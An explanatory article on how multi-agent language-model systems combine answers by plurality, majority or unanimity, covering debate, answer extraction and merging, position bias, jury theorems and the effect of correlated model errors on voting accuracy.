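# Plurality, majority and unanimity among language-model agents, and debate as a way to reach them

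## The three rules and what separates them

A large language model usually picks each piece of its text partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. A language-model agent is one instance of such a model that gives its own answer. The agents may be copies of one model or run on different models, and designers sometimes give each a persona or a speciality. A system that asks them all the same question needs a rule for turning their answers into one. Plurality selects the most frequent answer. Absolute majority requires an answer to get votes from more than half of the agents, and unanimity requires votes from all of them. Many systems also let the agents read one another's answers and revise their own before the final count, which researchers call multi-agent debate.

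There are two reasons to collect several answers to one question. One is that models have different strengths. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives programming, biological analysis and mathematical reasoning as examples. The other is statistical and applies even to copies of a single model. Its classical form is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets it out, the theorem concerns a question with two possible answers. If every juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the jurors err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows.

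Voting can work even better on questions with many possible answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can recover the right answer even when each attempt succeeds only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are spread out. If three of ten agents reach the right answer and the other seven each give a different wrong one, the right answer leads by three votes to one. The guide also reports a gain on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. A single chain of reasoning from PaLM-540B, an early Google model, scored 56.5%, and the most frequent answer among 40 chains scored 74.4%.

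The proviso about scattering matters because wrong answers can agree just as strongly as right ones, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. A large vote share is therefore evidence for an answer but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

### Definitions and five-agent examples

Let n be the number of agents, each with one vote, and v(a) the number that vote for answer a. A rule assigns an outcome to every possible combination of votes, and that outcome can be "no decision".

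- Plurality: a wins if v(a) > v(b) for every other answer b.
- Absolute majority: a wins if v(a) > n/2. That means three votes out of five, or 26 out of 50.
- Unanimity: a wins if v(a) = n.

In the table below, five agents vote and A is the answer in first place, or one of the two that share it.

| Votes | Plurality | Absolute majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | A | A | A |
| 3-1-1 | A | A | no decision |
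| 2-1-1-1 | A | no decision | no decision |
| 2-2-1 | no decision (tie) | no decision | no decision |

No row contains two different winners, and this holds for any number of agents. A unanimous answer has all n votes, which is more than n/2, so it also has an absolute majority. An answer with more than n/2 votes leaves fewer than n/2 for all its rivals together, so it also has the plurality. The converses are false, since A has a majority without unanimity in the 3-1-1 split and a plurality without a majority in the 2-1-1-1 split.

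The three rules differ in how often they produce no decision. Five votes can split in seven ways, ignoring which answer is which. Unanimity gives a decision for only one of these splits, 5-0. Absolute majority gives a decision for four, adding 4-1, 3-2 and 3-1-1. Plurality adds 2-1-1-1, and fails only on 2-2-1 and on five different answers. The seven splits are not equally likely, and their probabilities depend on the agents and the question.

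Plurality also differs from the other two rules because it compares an answer's votes with those for other answers, not with the size of the group. The winning share therefore has no fixed minimum. In a group of 50 agents, two votes are enough to win if the other 48 agents all give different answers. Absolute majority and unanimity both require a fixed share of the group, and setting that share between "just over half" and "all" gives intermediate rules such as a two-thirds majority.

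When there are only two possible answers and no agent abstains, plurality and absolute majority give the same result, because an answer that beats its only rival has more than half the votes. A test of only yes-or-no questions therefore cannot show any difference between the two rules. They can differ only when agents give at least three different answers, which happens easily with free-form questions, where an agent may write any number or phrase.

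### Why debate goes with the stricter rules

Plurality rarely leaves a large group without an answer, since it fails only when two or more answers tie for first place. Zhang and colleagues counted such ties in public data from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, where each run consists of 50 answers to one question. Ties occurred in 7.5% of runs on AIME, a mathematics competition with open answers, and in 0.8% of runs on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question. Ties are more likely in small groups. Three agents, for example, tie whenever each gives a different answer. The other two rules fail more easily than plurality, because a single dissenter blocks unanimity and an absolute majority requires one answer to get more than half the votes.

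If the agents' answers are too divided to satisfy the rule, the system could ask fresh copies of the same models, but their answers would come from the same distribution and would probably split in much the same way. Debate gives the agents something new to react to. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes debate as combining two older techniques, drawing several independent answers and having a model improve its own answer step by step. In the experiments in *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), agents under the consensus rules keep discussing until enough of them agree, and agents whose vote is tied discuss for another round before voting again.

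A system can also use one rule to choose an answer and another to end the discussion. In ReConcile, which Kaesberg cites, each agent attaches a confidence score to its answer. In every round, the answer with the highest combined confidence becomes the group's current choice, which is a weighted form of plurality, but the discussion ends only when the agents are unanimous.

The three rules never pick different winners from the same set of ballots, but debate can change the ballots. In the earlier 3-1-1 split, a system using absolute majority returns A at once. Under unanimity, the agents debate for another round, after which all five may vote for B. Two systems with the same agents and the same first answers can therefore return different final answers, because the stricter rule gives the agents time to change their minds. Whether those changes improve the answer is an empirical question.

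The word "debate" has another meaning in AI safety. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents compete to convince a human judge, who picks the winner. In multi-agent debate, the agents instead revise their own answers, and a rule applied to those answers determines the result.

### A survey that merges the three rules

*An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) gives the broadest count of how often each rule is used, covering 52 systems in which language-model agents work together. Fifteen of them had no collective decision among the agents or did not specify one; these include simulations of social life and workflows in which each agent hands its output to the next. In 23 of the other 37, the decision lay with one agent or, in a single case, with a small inner group.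 The paper calls this arrangement dictatorial, a standard term in voting theory. Usually the designers had assigned the deciding agent a role such as judge, leader or critic. The paper classes another 13 systems as plurality voting, and the remaining one chose whatever option scored highest on an externally supplied measure of benefit.

That last category includes more than plurality. Zhao and colleagues correctly define plurality as the most first-preference votes, but "for simplicity" they treat absolute majority and unanimous consensus as variations of it. In their appendix, they label five of the 13 systems "consensus" and four "relative majority", another name for plurality. In three more, the agents play a game whose rules prescribe a vote, and the last one imitates the US Supreme Court with nine agents as judges. These labels don't show how many of the 13 would return an answer if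 the votes split 2-1-1-1.

The shortcut does little harm in the paper, whose aim was to show how few kinds of decision method designers had tried, because all three rules give each agent one equal vote for one answer. It would do harm in a comparison of the rules, because it hides the cases in which they behave differently.

Election theory has long distinguished plurality, majority and unanimity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the German jurist Samuel von Pufendorf compared simple majority, qualified majority and unanimity in 1672. For choices between two options, Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that handles every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and, when the group is deadlocked and one voter switches sides, picks the option that gained the vote. Unanimity fails this last condition. If five agents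 split 3-2, they have no unanimous answer, and if one of the two dissenters joins the majority, the count is 4-1 and there is still no decision. For choices among more than two options, Robert Goodin and Christian List gave a separate characterisation of plurality rule in 2006.

Zhao and colleagues themselves rely on the distinction between a plurality and a majority in their experiments. One method they test, Bucklin voting, counts the agents' first choices and adds second choices only if no answer has an absolute majority. If a plurality were enough, the second choices would almost never be needed.

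### What authors mean by "majority" and "consensus"

In work on language models, "majority vote" nearly always means plurality. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a majority vote over sampled answers with a formula that selects the answer with the highest count and sets no threshold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives essentially the same formula under the same name, and *Semantic Voting* (2025) describes majority voting as selecting the most frequent candidate. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), despite its title, correctly calls the standard method of sampling and voting "plain plurality". Zhang and colleagues also make the distinction, noting that their winning label does not need half of the votes, "unlike a strict majority".

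The habit has exceptions, so it is not a safe guide. Kaesberg and colleagues use "majority consensus" for agreement above 50%, which is a true majority, and "simple voting" for plurality. Their abstract lists "majority voting" among the seven methods they compare, but none of the seven has that name in the description of the experiments. To find out which rule a system applies, a reader can check the formula or, if there isn't one, work out what the system would do with a 2-1-1-1 split.

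The word "consensus" is used even less consistently. For Zhao and colleagues, it means that every agent agrees. Kaesberg and colleagues use it for rules that require more than 50%, more than 66% or 100% agreement. Under these rules, each agent states whether it agrees with a shared draft instead of choosing among rival proposals. Zhang and colleagues use the term most loosely. They call the plurality winner the "consensus label", so a "wrong consensus" in their work may be an answer that most of the samples did not give. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, notes that it is sometimes unclear whether different papers understand consensus and majority voting in the same way. Tillmann defines consensus as a situation in which no one disagrees with a proposal or, better, everyone explicitly agrees.

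Some of the confusion over these terms is older than language models. British writers have traditionally used "relative majority" for what American writers call a plurality, and "absolute majority" for what Americans call a majority. In British usage, "majority" alone can also mean the most votes or the winner's lead over the runner-up. "Simple majority" means more than half of the votes cast in some texts and a plurality in others. The Texas Politics Project's *voting rules and election outcomes* avoids the problem by defining the plurality winner as the candidate with more votes than any other, "whether or not a majority".

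An agent that returns no usable answer in effect abstains, and whether an answer has a majority can then depend on whether abstentions are counted. Suppose that two of five agents abstain and the other three split 2-1. The leading answer has a majority of the three votes cast but not of the five agents. Likewise, four matching answers and one blank are unanimous among the votes cast but not among the agents. Tillmann's two versions of consensus also give different results in this case, because no agent has disagreed but one has not agreed. In the formulas above, n counts every agent, so a blank works against an absolute majority and rules out unanimity. Plurality has no denominator, and a blank affects it only by making or breaking a tie.

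## Turning written answers into votes

A language model usually writes several sentences of reasoning with an answer somewhere inside. Before a program can apply any of the three rules, it needs a ballot from each agent, which is the one item counted for that agent. Designers collect ballots in three main ways.

- Extracted answers. Each agent solves the problem alone, and a program pulls out its final answer and counts matches. Sample prompt: "Solve the problem. On the last line write RESULT: and then your answer, with nothing after it."
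- Choice from a list. Each agent sees all the answers and picks one. Sample prompt: "The group has come up with these four answers. Which is most likely to be right? Write its number."
- Acceptance of a draft. Each agent sees one answer and accepts or rejects it. Sample prompt: "The group's current answer is 36. Write ACCEPT if you think it is right. If not, write REJECT and give your own answer."

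A system can use both a model and a text search to turn written answers into votes. In experiments by Kaesberg and colleagues, a model extracts the solution from each agent's message. Under the voting rules, the agents then choose from a numbered list of these solutions. Under the consensus rules, a program searches each agent's message for a text pattern that shows agreement or disagreement. The pattern needs to be chosen carefully, since a search for "agree" also finds "disagree".

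### The same agents under each ballot

Suppose five agents each work on a problem alone and get 36, 40, 40, 45 and 50. The table shows how the same group could produce three different winners.

| Ballot | Votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted answers | two for 40, one each for 36, 45 and 50 | 40 |
| Choice from a list | three for 45, two for 40 | 45 |
| Acceptance of the draft "36" | four accept, one rejects | 36 |

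In the second row, the agents that had answered 36 and 50 read everyone's working and find the argument for 45 the most convincing. In the third, the agent with 36 answers first, so its answer becomes the draft, and three others accept it. The numbers are invented, but Kaesberg and colleagues observed the tendency shown in the last row. Agents often improved the first agent's answer instead of proposing their own.

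Condorcet's argument for voting assumes that votes are independent of one another. Only votes extracted from the agents' written answers meet that assumption, so the argument doesn't automatically apply to ballots that agents cast after reading each other's work.

### Reading the answer

A fixed format makes extraction much more reliable. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) told every agent to end its response with the final answer in curly brackets. On GSM8K, five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 94.0% with a vote and 88.7% after two rounds of debate. With an extraction method from earlier debate research, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 75.3%, so changing how a program read the answers reversed which one scored higher. Choi and colleagues blame parsing failures, in which the program marks a correct response as wrong because it can't find the answer.

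A strict answer format loses votes when a model doesn't follow it. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) studied votes among nine responses from a small mathematics model to 500 competition problems. A parser that looked for a mathematical expression anywhere in the response gave 54.9% accuracy. Accepting only answers inside a box, a common convention for mathematics models, left 36.5% of responses without a usable answer and cut accuracy to 37.4%. For a further-trained version of the model, which almost always used the box, the strict rule lowered accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points.

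The designer also has to decide whether to treat unreadable answers as abstentions or count them together as votes for one wrong answer. Gui and colleagues found that this choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on two science benchmarks where unreadable answers were rare. On an older collection of responses, 22.6% of which were unreadable, it changed accuracy by up to 49 points. The largest difference was for Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model, on a task with two options. Votes among nine of its responses were right 68.3% of the time when unreadable answers counted as abstentions, and 19.2% when they counted together as one wrong answer.

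Treating unreadable answers as abstentions is the better default for plurality, because they have nothing in common except that the program couldn't read them. It does not help the right answer reach an absolute majority of all agents. In the Vicuna case, the right answer made up more than half of all nine answers only 15.5% of the time.

### Merging equivalent answers

Even correctly extracted answers can split the vote if agents write the same value in different ways. For example, five agents might be asked for the probability that two fair coin tosses match. Three correctly find one half but write it as "0.5", "1/2" and "50%", while the other two make the same mistake and write "1/4". If the answers are compared as text, "1/4" wins the plurality with two votes.

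| Counting method | Votes | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | "1/4": 2; "0.5": 1; "1/2": 1; "50%": 1 | one quarter (wrong) |
| Equal values merged | one half: 3; one quarter: 2 | one half (right) |

Merging also gives the right answer an absolute majority. Without it, a system that requires a majority would make the agents debate only because they wrote the same answer in different notation.

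Real votes also split this way. On one algebra problem in the data of Gui and colleagues, four responses gave 11/2 and nine gave 5.5, and their parser counted these as different answers. The correct responses fell into more than one group on 123 of the 500 problems, but using the answer key to merge all correct forms raised accuracy by only 0.84 points. The splits that remained with a competent parser were therefore common but seldom decided the vote, though plain text matching does not offer the same protection.

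The usual remedy in mathematics, according to *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), is a symbolic checker, a program that uses algebra to recognise that 1/√3 and √3/3 are equal. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses a language model instead. Its prompt lists 0.75, 3/4, 75% and "three quarters" as the same answer and instructs the model to return the most frequent answer. The model can handle words as well as symbols, but it may group answers wrongly or miscount them.

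Merging can wrongly combine answers that mean different things. If a question asks for a percentage, "0.5" may mean half of one percent rather than one half, so the merging rule has to take the question into account. In an experiment, the rule must not use the answer key, because a deployed system won't have one. Gui and colleagues used the key only to measure how much perfect merging of the correct answers could add.

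### Choosing from a numbered list

When agents choose from a list, an answer's position can affect how many votes it gets. Kaesberg cites earlier research that found this effect when language models vote. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They put the correct option in position A for every question, then in B, C and D, and compared the scores.

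When the models replied directly with a letter, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking the models to think step by step narrowed the gap for six of the eight, including DeepSeek-V4, where it fell to 1.5 points. Models that produce long reasoning before they answer were almost unaffected by position. The gap was often wider in other languages. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese. With a ballot prompt that permits only a number, like the one Kaesberg and colleagues used, models lose the benefit of written reasoning when they vote.

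*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models picked candidates near the top of a list more often as the list grew longer, although the right answers were spread evenly through it.

Copies of one model tend to favor the same answer position, so adding more copies doesn't cancel the bias. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) reports how often models chose option A on two-option questions with the options shuffled. GPT-3.5 chose it 76% of the time and the small Qwen2.5-3B 21%, while GPT-4o was close to an even split. A simple precaution is to give each agent the options in its own random order, which spreads any position bias across the answers.

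Listing the answers as candidates can also bring back the splitting problem. Kaesberg and colleagues give each agent's solution its own number, so an answer given by two agents appears as two candidates. In the five-agent example above, 40 would be listed twice, and its supporters might divide their votes. Matching answers therefore have to be merged before they are listed, as well as before they are counted.

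### Breaking ties

Programs often break ties by an arbitrary fixed rule, such as taking the answer that came first, which can systematically favour some answers. Zhang and colleagues noticed that their rule could favour small numbers on AIME, where ties were most common. When they repeated the analysis with random tie-breaks, their main statistic changed by at most 0.009, so the rule did little harm there. Gui and colleagues average over random tie-breaks, so a correct answer that ties with one rival gets half a point. Ties are much more common when each agent may approve several answers.

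### Summaries, biographies and code

Two summaries of the same article will almost never match word for word, so counting exact matches would give every summary one vote. When Choi and colleagues tested debate on news summaries, they had no vote to compare it with and reported the best-scoring agent in each round. Two agents' biographies of a scientist may also agree only in part, for example on birthplace and career but not on a prize. Researchers have tried several substitutes for exact matching.

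One way to turn written answers into votes is to group them by meaning. A program called an embedder converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) clusters these lists and returns the answer nearest the centre of the largest cluster. *ModeX* (2026) compares answers by the words they share, so it can miss agreement between texts that have few words in common.

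Embedding takes little compute, but similar texts can have different answers, as when two solutions differ only in the last number. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) tested a general-purpose embedder on competition mathematics, with ten responses per question from Llama 3.1 8B. Selection by embedding was right 43.9% of the time, compared with 52.5% for counting final answers. Embeddings that they trained to place responses with the same final answer close together reached 52.6%. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) cuts off any response that exceeds the embedder's length limit, so a long biography might be grouped by its opening alone.

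A language model can also group the answers. *Calibrated?* (2026), which used GPT-5-mini to group medical answers, notes that several groupings can be valid, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction. The level of detail can determine whether the agents have reached a decision. If two agents recommend atorvastatin, one recommends another statin and two recommend surgery, "a statin" has an absolute majority but no single drug does.

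Another approach skips the grouping and asks a model to pick the response most consistent with the rest. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) gave a model eight responses at a time. On GSM8K, its picks were right 90.2% of the time, against 90.4% for counting. The method also worked on open-ended questions, where counting could not be used. On questions about common misconceptions, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1% to 67.7%. In one example, the answers were lists of names and no two lists matched, but the model chose the list whose names recurred most often in the others. Shuffling the responses barely changed overall accuracy. With 16 responses, however, accuracy on GSM8K fell, and Chen and colleagues suggest that long prompts and the model's poor counting caused the drop.

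Oh and Lee found that this method added 7 to 18% to running time and 8 to 20% to memory use. With a small model, it was also a poor substitute for counting answers. On competition mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B picked a response with the most common answer 72% of the time, compared with 64% for a random pick. Llama 3.3 70B did so 91% of the time. The model sometimes picks a better answer that most responses don't share, which may raise accuracy, but that choice is one model's judgement rather than a majority.

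Programs allow a more exact comparison because a computer can run them. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) runs all candidate programs on the same set of generated inputs, groups those that behave identically and picks the largest group. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, so it tests agreement rather than correctness. It does require generating inputs and running untrusted code safely. If the inputs are too few or too easy, programs that differ in rare cases end up in the same group. Overly strict comparison separates programs whose outputs differ only in form. In Chen and colleagues' test on data-science code, strict matching scored 29.8% and a more tolerant version 30.3%. Having a model pick without running anything scored 30.1%, so running the code helped little there.

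### A "majority vote" without a count

A software component named for voting may not count votes. Swarms, a framework for building multi-agent systems, has a component called MajorityVoting. According to its documentation, the agents answer concurrently, and the program passes their answers to an extra "consensus agent", which runs on GPT-5.4 by default. This agent evaluates the answers for qualities such as accuracy and depth, compares them and combines their best elements into a final response. The documented procedure has no step that extracts answers, counts matches or checks a threshold.

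If four agents answer 40 and one answers 45, the consensus agent may return 45, or an answer that nobody gave. This arrangement is dictatorial in the terms of Zhao and colleagues' survey. It may suit a task such as drafting an investment report, where there is nothing to count, but a user who needs a majority has to add a step that counts the final answers, which the component records under each agent's name.

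## How the threshold and the number of agents change the result

The designer has to decide how many agents must give the same answer for the system to accept it. A higher threshold makes wrong answers rarer but leaves more questions unanswered. If the agents err independently, simple arithmetic gives the exact trade-off. Real models often err on the same questions, which weakens a unanimity rule more than a majority rule.

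### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent independently picks the right one with probability 0.7. In a group of three, all the agents are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, since any of the three could be the one that errs. The majority answer is therefore right 78.4% of the time.

Requiring all three agents to agree gives the right answer 34.3% of the time, the wrong answer 2.7% of the time (0.3³ = 0.027), and no answer the other 63%. When the agents agree, they are right 92.7% of the time (34.3/37).

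With five agents, the chances that exactly five, four or three are right are 0.168, 0.360 and 0.309. They add up to 0.837, the success rate of an absolute majority. Swapping 0.7 and 0.3 gives the chances that exactly five, four or three agents choose the wrong answer.

| Votes required | How often there is an answer | How often that answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 83.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 55.9% | 94.5% |
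| 5 of 5 | 17.1% | 98.6% |

With two options, the reliability of a result depends only on the winner's lead. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each vote against divides them by 7/3. A 4-1 split has the same lead as a 3-0 vote, so the winning answer is right 92.7% of the time in both cases. After a 3-2 split, it is right 70% of the time, the same as a single agent's answer.

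This also shows when a system of three agents should require unanimity. Accepting a majority adds only the 2-1 splits, which are right 70% of the time. They are worth accepting if a wrong answer does less than 7/3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If it does five times as much harm, the system should leave those questions unanswered.

### Four possible answers

Suppose five agents choose an answer by plurality. Each agent gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2.

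- Three or more agents are right with probability 0.317, and the right answer wins.
- Exactly two are right with probability 0.346. The other three votes can fall on the wrong answers in 27 equally likely ways. In six of them the votes all differ, and the right answer wins 2-1-1-1. In 18, two of them match, and a random draw settles the 2-2-1 tie. In three, all of them match, and the wrong answer wins 3-2. The right answer therefore wins (6 + 9)/27, or 5/9, of the time.
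- If one agent or none is right, at least two of the wrong votes match, and the right answer loses.

Plurality is right with probability 0.317 + 0.346 × 5/9 = 0.509, or about 51%, which is only about 11 percentage points higher than a single agent's 40%.

An absolute majority needs three of the five votes. The right answer gets them with probability 0.317 and each of the three wrong answers with probability 0.058, so a majority exists 49% of the time. When it exists, the majority is correct 65% of the time. All five agents agree only 1.1% of the time.

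Adding agents moves the two rules in opposite directions. The larger figures here come from a normal approximation.

| Agents | Plurality is right | An absolute majority exists |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51% | 49% |
| 51 | over 90% | about 7% |
| 101 | about 99% | about 2% |

In a large group, the vote shares settle near 40% for the right answer and 20% for each of the three wrong ones. The right answer almost always has the most votes but almost never more than half. A system that requires an absolute majority would therefore send nearly every question to debate, even though a plurality vote would almost always pick the right answer.

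### The jury theorem for two options and for many

Condorcet's theorem covers choices between two options by independent voters who are each right more than half the time. In the formal version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the majority's chance of being right rises with each increase in group size, counting only odd sizes, and approaches certainty.

Going from three agents to five shows why accuracy increases. Two extra votes can change the winner only if the leading answer is ahead by one vote and both extra votes go against it. When each agent is right 70% of the time, as above, the extra votes correct a wrong 2-1 result with probability 0.093 and overturn a right one with probability 0.040. The difference, 0.053, is the rise from 78.4% to 83.7%. When agents are right less than half the time, this difference is negative, so a larger group does worse.

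An agent that is right 40% of the time fails Condorcet's condition, yet plurality succeeded with such agents in the four-option case. List and Goodin (2001) proved more generally, in *Epistemic Democracy*, that if every voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option is more likely than any other to win the plurality. Its chance of winning converges to 1 as the group grows.

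The proof of the claim about finite groups pairs up vote counts. For any count in which a wrong option wins, swapping its votes with those of the right option gives a count in which the right option wins. The second count is more probable than the first, because the larger number of votes goes to the option that voters are more likely to choose.

The right option can be more likely than any other to win a plurality vote and still win less than half the time. List and Goodin calculated its chance of winning among three options, counting ties as failures. If each voter chooses the right option with probability 0.5 and the other two with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the right option wins 66.4% of the time with 11 voters and 93.7% with 51. If those probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, it wins 26.8% of the time with 11 voters and only 48.9% with 1,001.

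The difference between those examples is the margin, the probability of the right answer minus that of the most popular wrong one. Choi and colleagues built a guarantee on it. Let n be the number of agents, K the number of possible answers and Δ the margin. If n > K/Δ², then

P(plurality is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−n(Δ/√K − 1/√n)²).

In the four-option example, K is 4 and the margin Δ is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the theorem applies only to groups of more than 100 agents. At 101 agents it guarantees a success rate only slightly above zero, although the true rate is about 99%. The guarantee reaches 63% at 400 agents and 98% at 900. The theorem is more useful for showing that halving the margin quadruples the number of agents required. Choi and colleagues give a sharper result for small groups in an appendix.

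Both theorems assume that the right answer is the likeliest one. If a wrong answer is likelier, plurality converges on the wrong answer instead.

### What ranked ballots could add

Plurality uses only each agent's first choice. If seven agents rank three answers, ignoring the rest of the ranking can change the winner.

| Agents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
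| 2 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A wins the plurality with three votes. But four of the seven agents prefer B to A, and five prefer B to C, so B beats each rival head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. Plurality rejects B here because A's opponents split their first choices between B and C. If C were removed, its two supporters would switch to B, which would then beat A by 4-3. C loses either way, but its presence changes the winner, so plurality also violates a second standard criterion, independence of irrelevant alternatives.

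B wins here under several other rules. No answer has four first choices, so Bucklin voting adds the second choices, giving B seven votes, C four and A three. B also wins under the Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking.

In theory, rules that use voters' full rankings can find the right option noticeably more often than plurality. List and Goodin compared plurality with four such rules for 51 voters, whose first choices had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Plurality found the right option 66.6% of the time, and the other rules found it between 73.7% and 77.5% of the time. With a clearer favourite, at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, every rule was right about 99% of the time. These figures depend on an assumption about how voters fill in their lower ranks.

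### Ten agents on three benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested these rules in 2024 on eight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4. For each question, ten copies of one model independently ranked the options, and the baseline was a randomly chosen copy's first choice. The questions came from MMLU, its harder ten-option version MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

Plurality changed accuracy by -0.4 to +6.9 points. The largest gain was for GPT-4 on MMLU, from 75.6% to 82.5%. In 16 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain was below one point.

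Ranked ballots added little. The largest gain over plurality was 2.3 points, by the Borda count with Llama 3 8B on MMLU-Pro, and this model often failed to produce valid rankings. With GPT-4 on MMLU, plurality beat every ranked rule by 0.6 points.

Three agents were usually enough to improve on one, but two were not, and the GPT models did worse in pairs than alone. Two agents that disagree have no majority, so adding a second agent uses more compute without providing a way to resolve disagreements.

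Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the ten agents with voters that chose at random. Most voting rules kept their accuracy until about four of the ten were random, and plurality lost less accuracy than some more elaborate rules. Random votes do less damage than a shared mistake because they are spread across the options. With four options, four random voters add one vote to each on average, while four agents that make the same mistake add four votes to one wrong option.

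### When agents share an error

Ten copies of Llama 3 70B scored only 0.6 points more than one copy on MMLU, although under the jury theorem a large group should be almost certain to be right. The theorem fails here because the model's chance of being right varies from question to question. The copies answer a given question independently, in the sense that each samples its own text, but if the model usually gets that question wrong, most of the copies will too. Adding copies only makes the group more likely to choose the model's most common answer.

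Voters' errors can be correlated even when the voters don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such correlations to common causes, such as evidence that misleads everyone. For language models, one such cause is a mistake in the training data. In a more realistic jury theorem that allows for misleading questions, accuracy levels off below 100% as the group grows.

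Suppose we change the two-option case so that one question in five misleads every agent into the wrong answer. On the rest, the agents err independently and are each right 87.5% of the time. Each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, because 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7.

| | Independent errors | Shared error on one question in five |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three is right | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| Majority of five is right | 83.7% | 78.7% |
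| Three agents agree | 37.0% | 73.8% |
| They are right when they agree | 92.7% | 72.7% |
| Five agents agree | 17.1% | 61.0% |
| They are right when they agree | 98.6% | 67.2% |

The majority's accuracy falls by a few points and can never exceed 80%, however many agents are added. Unanimity loses most of its value. The agents always agree on the same wrong answers to the trap questions, so adding agents makes unanimous right answers rarer without reducing the number of unanimous wrong ones. A unanimous answer from five agents is therefore less likely to be right than one from three.

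### How often different models make the same mistake

Using different models should help if their errors differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company and architecture, so picking the best model from each company doesn't guarantee a diverse panel.

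In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier research and any surprising event pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction.

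Mixing models still reduces the correlation between agents' errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured this correlation for pairs of agents, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions. The average was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different Qwen models and 0.47 for models from different companies. The trap example above has a correlation of 0.58, which is within the range of real systems.

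On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, voting among repeated answers from one model stopped improving at about eight answers, and its accuracy was 43.3% with 32. Voting among four different models with one answer each reached 70.0%. That gap also reflects differences in the models' strength, but Liu still found gains of 12.5 to 16.7 points on the same problems after matching for accuracy. On GPQA and the 2025 AIME, the gain after matching almost disappeared. Liu notes that the vote does not beat the strongest model when the models differ greatly in strength.

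### Unanimity as a filter

A system can use unanimity to decide which answers to trust, and leave the rest for a person, a stronger model or further discussion. Its weakness is the share of questions on which all the agents give the same wrong answer. Liu calls this the shared-error floor and derives a formula for it:

floor = s^M × the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of ((1 − a)k + j)/(k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1.

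M is the number of models, a is their average accuracy, and ρ is the correlation of their errors. The product is the chance that all of them are wrong. The other factor uses s, the chance that a wrong model gives the particular wrong answer that attracts the others.

Four models with 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors would all be wrong on 12.3% of questions, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. If there is only one possible wrong answer, s is 1 and the minimum rate of unanimous wrong answers is also 12.3%. If wrong models choose the most common wrong answer only half the time, s is 0.5 and the minimum falls to 0.5⁴ × 12.3%, or 0.8%. Unanimity is therefore safer on questions with many plausible wrong answers.

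The formula assumes one popular error per question. On MMLU-Pro it predicted a floor of 41%, but the measured figure was 14.3%. A version that allows several popular errors predicted 15.5%.

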